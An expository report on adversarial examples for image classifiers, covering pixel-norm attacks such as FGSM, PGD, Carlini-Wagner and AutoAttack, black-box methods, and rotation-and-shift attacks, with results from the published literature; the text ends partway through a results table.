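# Adversarial Examples: How Small Pixel Changes, Rotations and Shifts Fool Image Classifiers, and Why Certificates Are Needed

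## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, without changing the right answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The alteration may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be obvious but leave what the picture shows unchanged. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a classifier that was right on 92.62% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. When an attacker could rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels horizontally and vertically, trying combinations until the classifier made a mistake, accuracy fell to 2.80%.

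Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples* that such inputs matter because an attacker might exploit them and because they suggest that neural networks are not robust, even when they do well on ordinary tests. They give the second reason more weight, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can just cover or remove the sign.

### Images, classifiers and datasets

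To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image is a list of 784 brightness values, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that black is 0 and white is 1. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072. In this report, x stands for such a list and y for the image's correct label.

A classifier computes a score s(x, c) for every class c, and its prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score. How safely the correct class wins is the margin:

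margin(x, y) = s(x, y) − the largest s(x, c) among the other classes c

A negative margin means an error. The loss also measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and it suits calculus better because it varies smoothly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on increases. Training computes the gradient with respect to the network's internal weights and changes them in the opposite direction to lower the loss, many thousands of times. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels to find a direction to change the picture that raises the loss.

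Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. If the picture moves, the filter responses move with it, a property called equivariance. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied vision transformers directly to image classification. These models cut the picture into square patches and process them as a language model processes words, with a code for each patch's position. Their layers lack the built-in equivariance of convolutions. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size, but matched or beat them after training on much larger datasets.

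Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 10,000 for testing. ImageNet contains about 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Engstrom and colleagues used them at 299 by 299 pixels, which makes each one a list of about 268,000 numbers.

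### The discovery of 2013

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected a network that does well on new photographs to be stable in the immediate neighbourhood of each one, since a minute change to the pixels does not turn one object into another. To test this they picked an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

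minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to F(x + r) = l, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum, c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with the standard optimisation routine L-BFGS. The first term keeps the change small and the second moves the prediction towards l. They searched over the weight c to set the balance between the two.

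The method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Whether a change fools a classifier depends on its direction as well as its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes of only about 0.06, in directions chosen to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

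More surprisingly, the altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks with different layouts on one half and a third network on the other, and altered test images to fool one of the three. The table shows the share of these images that each network misclassified.

| Change to the test images | Attacked network | Different layout, same half | Same layout, other half |
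|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes have a modest effect on the network trained on other data, about two and a half times that of noise. When the changes are enlarged to 0.1, they fool that network on 43% of images, while noise of the same size has almost no effect. This is hard to explain if each network's flaws are random products of its own training run.

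Researchers had studied deliberate evasion of classifiers before Szegedy and colleagues. Serban and colleagues date the first publication to 2004, on emails altered to get past linear spam filters, and *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the work from there to attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The closest parallel is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, which first appeared in 2013 and went online in 2017. They too followed the gradient, and made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. Their main target was PDF malware detection. An attacker can always add objects to a PDF file but cannot easily remove them without breaking it, so they allowed only additions. Five to ten added keywords were enough to get past a linear classifier almost every time. Szegedy and colleagues contributed the finding that deep networks, the best image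 classifiers of the day, fail under changes a person can barely see.

### Which changes count

Researchers do not agree on one definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary picture. Most of the literature uses a narrower definition based on a perturbation set S(x), which contains all the versions of x that the attacker may submit. An adversarial example is then an image x′ in S(x) whose correct label is still y but for which F(x′) ≠ y.

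For a pixel attack, S(x) is usually a norm ball, meaning all images x + δ with ‖δ‖ no larger than some limit ε. Two norms dominate:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel separately and lets all of them change at once. The ℓ2 norm limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended networks, adopted the already common limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) still compares networks under these limits. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows one colour value to move by half its range, or all 3,072 of them by about 2.3/255 each. For a spatial attack, S(x) contains moved copies of the picture, such as every rotation up to 30 degrees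 combined with every shift up to three pixels.

A change to an image produces an adversarial example only if the correct label stays the same. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) gives the example of a 6 that becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, so a classifier should change its output from "6" to "9". A perturbation set for digits may therefore include moderate rotations, but not all rotations.

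Images that show no recognizable object are another awkward case. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that look like television static and that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Labelling such an image "cat" is plainly a defect, but the image has no correct label for the change to preserve. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, handle this formally with an imagined perfect labeller that may also answer "none of these". Under the narrower definition, static is not an adversarial example. Neither is an unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong, so the 7.38% of test images that Engstrom and colleagues' classifier missed before any attack are ordinary errors.

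Small pixel changes can alter the correct label too. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also examined a network with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. Within that limit, they made images that people read as a different digit. The network agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the images they made by hand. The proof was sound, but it covered too large a set of perturbations, including some that changed the correct label, so it guaranteed the wrong answer for those images.

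Even at the usual limit of 8/255, far below 0.4, an attack may change what an image appears to show. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which attacks at 8/255 beat the team's best network. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions, and by the team's criterion 727 no longer passed as pictures of the labelled object. In 39% of those, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Three raters are a small sample, and the network was trained against attacks, which tends to make the changes that fool it more convincing to people too. Still, the network may be unfairly marked wrong on about 7% of the test set.

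### Why distance is not similarity

Researchers still use norm balls because labeling every altered image by hand would be slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the altered image can keep the original's label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, therefore recommends using the largest ε that doesn't change the class.

Two images can look the same and still be far apart in pixel distance. Suppose a picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, with the pattern continuing at the edge. A person would call it the same picture, but every pixel has switched between black and white, so each value has changed by the full range. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255 (roughly 0.031). At CIFAR-10 size, the ℓ2 distance is √3072, about 55, against a limit of 0.5. A blank grey rectangle,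 with every value at 0.5, has no stripes, yet it is only half as far from the original as the shifted picture is in either norm.

Photographs are less extreme, but they do have edges and fine texture. Engstrom and colleagues note that a small rotation or shift can be a large change in any such norm. A norm ball of the usual size therefore leaves out most of the rotated or shifted copies that a person would accept.

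Two images can also be close in ℓ2 distance but belong to different classes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same length left the bird recognizable. They also proved that building a distance that places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class is as hard as solving the classification problem itself, because one could then label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

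### What the attacker knows, and how to count failures

A threat model combines a perturbation set with a statement of what the attacker knows and what queries they can make. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output, perhaps a limited number of times. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues complain that researchers often choose these rules for convenience. In one of their examples, a pirate evades a copyright filter to stream a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because viewers will accept any change that leaves the fight watchable.

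With the threat model fixed, three measures describe a classifier on n test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ:

clean accuracy = (number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

robust accuracy = (number of i with F(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)) / n

certified accuracy = (number of i for which a proof exists that F(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)) / n

Researchers want to know a classifier's robust accuracy, but computing it exactly for norm balls is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound, because an attack that finds an error proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, while an attack that finds none may have missed one.

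A certificate works from below. In the formulation of Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, it shows that the smallest margin anywhere in S(x) is still positive, either with certainty or, for methods that rely on random sampling, with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. When a certificate fails, the image may be vulnerable or the method too crude to tell. Hence, leaving aside the small chance of error in the sampling methods:

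certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack

The 2.80% accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues measured is the right-hand end of this chain. Their attack tried only a grid of angles and shifts, and testing more of them could have lowered the figure but not raised it, so the true robust accuracy is between 0 and 2.80%. If the same attack had left accuracy at 90%, the true figure could have been anywhere from 0 to 90%.

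## Finding small pixel changes with gradients

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow because it had to run an optimisation routine to completion for every image and every trial value of the weight c. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single gradient step is often enough to find an adversarial example.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

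Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small change δ, the loss is nearly linear:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The limit on one pixel value does not depend on the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately, choosing δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. The result is

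x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), and no other change in the ℓ∞ ball raises it more. Computing g takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. After adding the step, the attacker clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. To get a particular wrong label t, the attacker uses the gradient of loss(x, t) and subtracts the step. Under an ℓ2 limit, the same reasoning gives a step along g itself, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists as the fast gradient value method.

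Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with a photograph of a panda. They used ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same, but GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, about eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. Its justification was that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method is exact because the score is linear in the pixels. The attack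 raised the error rate of one such classifier, which told 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

A linear classifier also shows how such small changes add up. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. The attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.0314. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314 to the score, and together they add about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017, which is 55 times less.

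The factor of 55 is √3,072, so it grows with the number of values in the image. For an ImageNet photograph, which has 268,000 values, it is about 518. The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. With 60% of the signs right, the score moves by a fifth of 0.96, or 0.19, which is eleven times the random figure.

Although deep networks are not linear, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the target class's score changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The correlation was above 0.9 for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed near-linearity as the main reason that adversarial examples exist.

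### Many steps: projected gradient descent

One gradient step usually produces a wrong label, but seldom one the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on 1,000 images it classified correctly, and looked for the smallest ε that worked. A single step always reached some wrong label, with an average ε of 0.004, or about 1/255 of the brightness range. It reached a randomly chosen label only 2% of the time, however large they made ε. Many small steps, with the gradient recomputed at each one, reached the chosen label 99% of the time at an average ε of 0.01. The gradient at the original image is reliable only near that image, so a long step in that direction can overshoot.

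*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the repeated version standard under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). "Projected" means that after each step the attacker moves the image back to the nearest point in the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball, this only requires clipping each pixel value.

```
given: image x, label y, limit ε, step size α, steps T, restarts R

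repeat R times:
    x′ = x + random change, each entry between −ε and ε
    clip every entry of x′ to the range 0 to 1
    repeat T times:
        g  = gradient of loss(x′, y) with respect to x′
        x′ = x′ + α · sign(g)
        clip every entry of x′ to within ε of x
        clip every entry of x′ to the range 0 to 1
        if F(x′) ≠ y: stop and return x′
return "no adversarial example found"
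```

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and α to 2/255. They tested a network that they had trained on attacked images. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that the PGD code in three common attack libraries doesn't stop at the first success. Successful attacks often need fewer than ten steps, so the remaining steps are wasted. When an image is robust, the attack often returns to a version it has already tried, because most pixel values are at the limit of the allowed change and can move only by fixed amounts. Nothing after the start is random, so the attack then repeats the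 same loop. Stopping early often cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on several ImageNet networks.

### Why following the gradient works

PGD climbs the loss surface by following the gradient. A deep network's loss surface has many peaks, so PGD could easily stop at a low one and miss a much higher one. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss was lower between them. Yet the peaks around any one image all had similar heights, with no outliers.

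They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that a rare, much higher peak could still exist, and 100,000 starting points cover almost none of a space with 3,072 dimensions. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) gives their conjecture some theoretical support. It proves that this kind of climb quickly gets close to a local maximum, and partly explains why the maxima have similar values. But the proof covers only networks with random initial weights, before any training.

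The large number of pixels probably helps the attacker too. In the linear example, no single pixel matters much, and a change that has the wrong sign at many pixels still moves the score a long way. An attacker who can adjust thousands of values needs only one of a huge number of combinations that work about equally well.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for an error. Carlini and Wagner fixed the error they wanted, a target label t, and looked for the smallest change that would cause it:

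minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = the larger of 0 and [the highest score among classes other than t, minus s(x′, t)]

The function f reaches zero once t has the highest score, and after that the search only minimizes the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar method, but with cross-entropy instead of a difference of scores. The gradient of cross-entropy can be tiny near the original image and much larger near the adversarial one, so a value of c large enough to start the search will outweigh the size term later. On MNIST, using cross-entropy made the changes about a quarter larger.

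Carlini and Wagner kept pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. They used 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that worked, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

The attack succeeded on every image tested. For a random target label, the average ℓ2 size of the change was 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, 0.96 is about half a brightness step per pixel value. The attack also beat defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, largely by making the gradient vanish. The attack was 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ℓ2 attacks, but took no more than a few minutes.

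### AutoAttack

By 2020 there were many attacks, most with settings to tune, and the people who tuned them were often the ones proposing the defence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack. They also repaired two weaknesses of PGD: its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy.

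Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best image found.

Cross-entropy loss can be high even when the network's answer is right. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. The loss is 1.66, but the answer is still right. If the correct class instead gets 0.45 and one wrong class gets 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. *SDM* (2026), which proposes an attack of the same name, shows that this happens in practice. On the CIFAR-10 images where SDM succeeded and PGD failed, PGD reached a higher average loss, 1.19 against 1.03.

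Cross-entropy also fails when a network's scores are very large. The probability of the correct class then rounds to 1, and the computed gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this by dividing one difference of scores by another:

DLR = −(s(x, y) − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. Replacing the loss lowered accuracy more than repairing the step size did. Across 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with DLR.

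The four attacks in AutoAttack fail on different networks. For each attack, the last column of the table shows how far it fell behind the most successful of the four on its worst network.

| Part | How it searches | Largest shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Climbs the loss towards any wrong label | 89 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Aims at each of nine wrong labels in turn | under 12 |
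| FAB | Uses gradients to find the smallest change that works | 59 |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes, using scores but no gradients | 70 |

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with drops of more than ten points for 13 networks. On one CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted DLR reduced it to zero. The exception was a network whose creators had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with far less computation.

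AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it leaves researchers few choices to make. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. RobustBench uses it to score the defended networks in its ranking, including all 186 that *VanillaBench* compares. Researchers sometimes shorten it to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, which gives accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, to which researchers could add other tests.

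### Attacks without access to gradients

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can craft adversarial images against a similar network and hope that they also fool the target. If no similar network is available, the attacker can train a substitute on images labeled with the target's outputs, then run an ordinary gradient attack on it.

How well this works depends on how similar the two networks are. Mądry and colleagues tested their defended CIFAR-10 network with adversarial images made using three networks: the defended network itself, a copy trained separately in the same way, and a copy trained only on ordinary images. The table shows the defended network's accuracy on each set of images. Its accuracy before any attack was 87.3%.

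| Attack | Made on the network itself | Made on a defended copy | Made on an ordinary copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not tested |

Images made on the ordinary copy had almost no effect on the network. Of the three attacks, the one using Carlini and Wagner's loss was the strongest when its images were made on the network itself but the weakest when they were made on the defended copy, perhaps because it relied more on details specific to one network. To make images more likely to fool other networks, Carlini and Wagner suggested continuing the attack after the label changes, until the wrong class leads by a comfortable margin. Images made this way on an ordinary network also fooled one trained with defensive distillation.

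If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient directly. Take a direction u and a small number h, submit x + h·u and x − h·u, and compute

slope along u ≈ (loss(x + h·u) − loss(x − h·u)) / 2h

Estimating a single gradient one pixel value at a time takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and more than half a million for an ImageNet photograph. Testing a modest number of random directions and combining the results takes fewer queries. The estimate is noisy, but as the linear example shows, a change can fool the classifier even when many of its signs are wrong.

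Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the classifier's scores toward a wrong answer. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image, fewer than it would take to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel on CIFAR-10. Square Attack is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it was most often the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks.

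When a system returns only a label, small changes to the original image usually don't change the output. The attacker therefore starts with an image that already gets a wrong label, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original until just before the label becomes correct. The attacker then makes small random moves along this boundary and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while the label stays wrong. The attack succeeds if the image ends up inside the perturbation set. It needs neither scores nor gradients, though it may need many queries.

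### How far the results can be trusted

Gradient attacks usually reduce an undefended network's accuracy to near zero within a few steps. Defended networks are harder to judge, and the measured accuracy can depend on which attack someone runs and even on whose code they use.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful changes that any of the attacks found. For ℓ∞ changes, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, while FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10. No attack scored 100%. The scores compare the attacks only with each other, so even smaller successful changes may exist.

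The same attack could also score very differently in different software libraries. For ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code, which used a different loss by default. For changes measured by their total absolute size on CIFAR-10, it scored 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in a third version, whose five restarts used up the budget. Some of these gaps would shrink with more computing time, but a researcher who runs a downloaded attack with its default settings may not notice that it is performing badly.

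Watching an attack's progress is also an unreliable way to check robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained to classify greyscale images of clothing. Networks trained against attacks of different strengths had clearly different robust accuracies, but the loss rose in much the same way on all of them, and successive gradients were about equally well aligned. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. This small study tested only one simple design, so larger networks may behave differently.

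AutoAttack is no longer the strongest test available for many defences. Margin Decomposition, a newer attack reviewed in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended networks. Talluri also describes 2025 research on defences that clean each image with a generative model before classifying it. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the cleaning step incorrectly, and correcting them removed much of the apparent robustness.

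## Fooling a classifier by rotating and shifting the image

A pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image can adjust 3,072 numbers. An attacker who rotates and shifts the image chooses only three: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Three numbers are too few to design a pattern for one particular network, and a photographer can make the same sort of change by accidentally tilting the camera. Yet these changes can make ordinary classifiers misclassify most of their test images.

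### How a program rotates a picture

Suppose we measure positions from the centre of the image, with u running across and v running down. Rotating by an angle θ and then shifting by δu and δv pixels moves the content at (u, v) to a new position (u′, v′):

```
[ u′ ]   [ cos θ   −sin θ ] [ u ]   [ δu ]
[ v′ ] = [ sin θ    cos θ ] [ v ] + [ δv ]
```

With a turn of 30 degrees and a shift of 3 pixels to the right, content at (10, 0) moves to (11.66, 5).

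There is no pixel at 11.66, so in practice the program works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it computes where in the original the content came from. That position usually falls between four pixels, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them:

new value = sum over the four neighbours of value × (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance)

If the position is a quarter of a pixel to the right of one column and halfway between two rows, the two neighbours on the left get a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 each, and the two on the right get 0.125 each.

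Averaging blurs fine detail. Shifting the picture of black and white columns, each one pixel wide, by half a pixel turns the stripes into uniform grey, because every new value is the average of a black pixel and a white one. Photographs lose much less detail, but when one is rotated by a few degrees, the averaging still changes nearly every pixel value a little.

Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame. A turn of 30 degrees removes about 15% of a square picture and leaves an equally large area empty along the edges. The program has to fill that area, usually with black, or else with a mirror image of the content next to the border.

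### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, looked for the smallest geometric change that makes a classifier change its answer, much as Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest pixel change. This requires a way to compare the size of a rotation with the size of a shift. The ordinary ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed images does not work well. Once a white shape on a black background no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further does not increase the distance.

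Fawzi and Frossard instead measured the length of a path. They imagined moving the picture from its original position to the new one in tiny steps, added up the ℓ2 change at each step, and took the shortest such route. Dividing by the ℓ2 length of the image gives a score for each image:

invariance score = (length of the shortest path to a transformation that changes the label) / ‖x‖₂

Their program starts from the unaltered image and tries a grid of transformations, nearest first, until the label changes. The grid has steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for scale.

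Two MNIST classifiers had nearly the same error rates, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their average scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1, so the more accurate one was easier to fool. Accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier handles shifted ones. Scores were generally much lower on CIFAR-10, where Fawzi and Frossard tested convolutional networks with one, two and three layers. The deeper networks were harder to fool. But even with the three-layer network, for images with average or lower scores, a person could hardly tell the original from the shifted, rotated and scaled version that fooled it.

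Searching the grid takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced it with a gradient method called ManiFool. At each step, the method computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, keeps only the part that a rotation, shift or other allowed transformation can produce, and moves the image slightly in that direction. It repeats this for several wrong labels and keeps the smallest transformation that fools the classifier.

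On MNIST, ManiFool's fooling shifts were about 9% longer on average than those from the grid method (1.68 against 1.54). With rotation and scaling added, the results were nearly equal (1.26 against 1.25), and ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image, compared with 29.5 for the grid. That speed made it practical to test ImageNet networks. In one example, a barely visible transformation made AlexNet label a horse as a basset hound. Within a family of networks, deeper ones were again harder to fool, but ResNet-18 was easier to fool than the shallower VGG-16.

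Kanbak and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network for one extra pass on images that ManiFool had transformed, which raised its average score from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass on randomly transformed images raised it only to 1.55.

### Moving each pixel separately

A rotation moves the whole picture rigidly. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel its own small displacement, so that the picture bends as if someone had printed it on rubber. They looked for displacements that minimise

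(score of the strongest other class − score of the target class, while this is positive) + τ × (sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements)

The second term keeps the bending smooth by penalizing differences in how neighbouring pixels move. Shifting the entire picture by the same amount therefore adds no penalty.

On every ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 network the team tested, the attack produced the wrong label they had chosen more than 98% of the time. On ImageNet, it made a network label a mountain bike as a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat, mostly by moving pixels on the bike. The team also showed 93 people original ImageNet pictures beside their altered versions for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered picture 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

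Networks trained to resist pixel attacks were less protected against the bending attack. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, FGSM succeeded on 22.8% of images and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 21.4%, but the bending attack succeeded on 49.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the bending attack, since the team set a fixed limit on the pixel attacks but not on the displacements.

Bending a CIFAR-10 image to fool a classifier still means using gradients to choose 2,048 numbers, two for each of the image's 1,024 pixels. So it remained possible that only a carefully optimised distortion could fool a classifier this effectively.

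### Three ways to search over angle and shift

In work first circulated in 2017 and published in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues showed that rotations and shifts alone can fool image classifiers. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They filled the empty borders with black. They tested standard convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

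They searched for fooling transformations in three ways:

- **Gradient search.** Bilinear interpolation lets the attacker compute how the loss changes with the angle and the shifts. Starting from a random transformation, the search takes 200 steps uphill, each covering 1% of the allowed range.
- **Worst of ten.** The attacker tries ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
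- **Grid search.** The attacker tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, 775 in all. The angles are 2 degrees apart.

Only the gradient search needs white-box access. A grid search takes little compute because a rotation and shift have only three parameters. It would be infeasible for pixel attacks, where even two choices for each of 3,072 values would give 2^3072 combinations.

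The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary networks on unaltered images, after one random transformation, and under the grid search.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only | Grid, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
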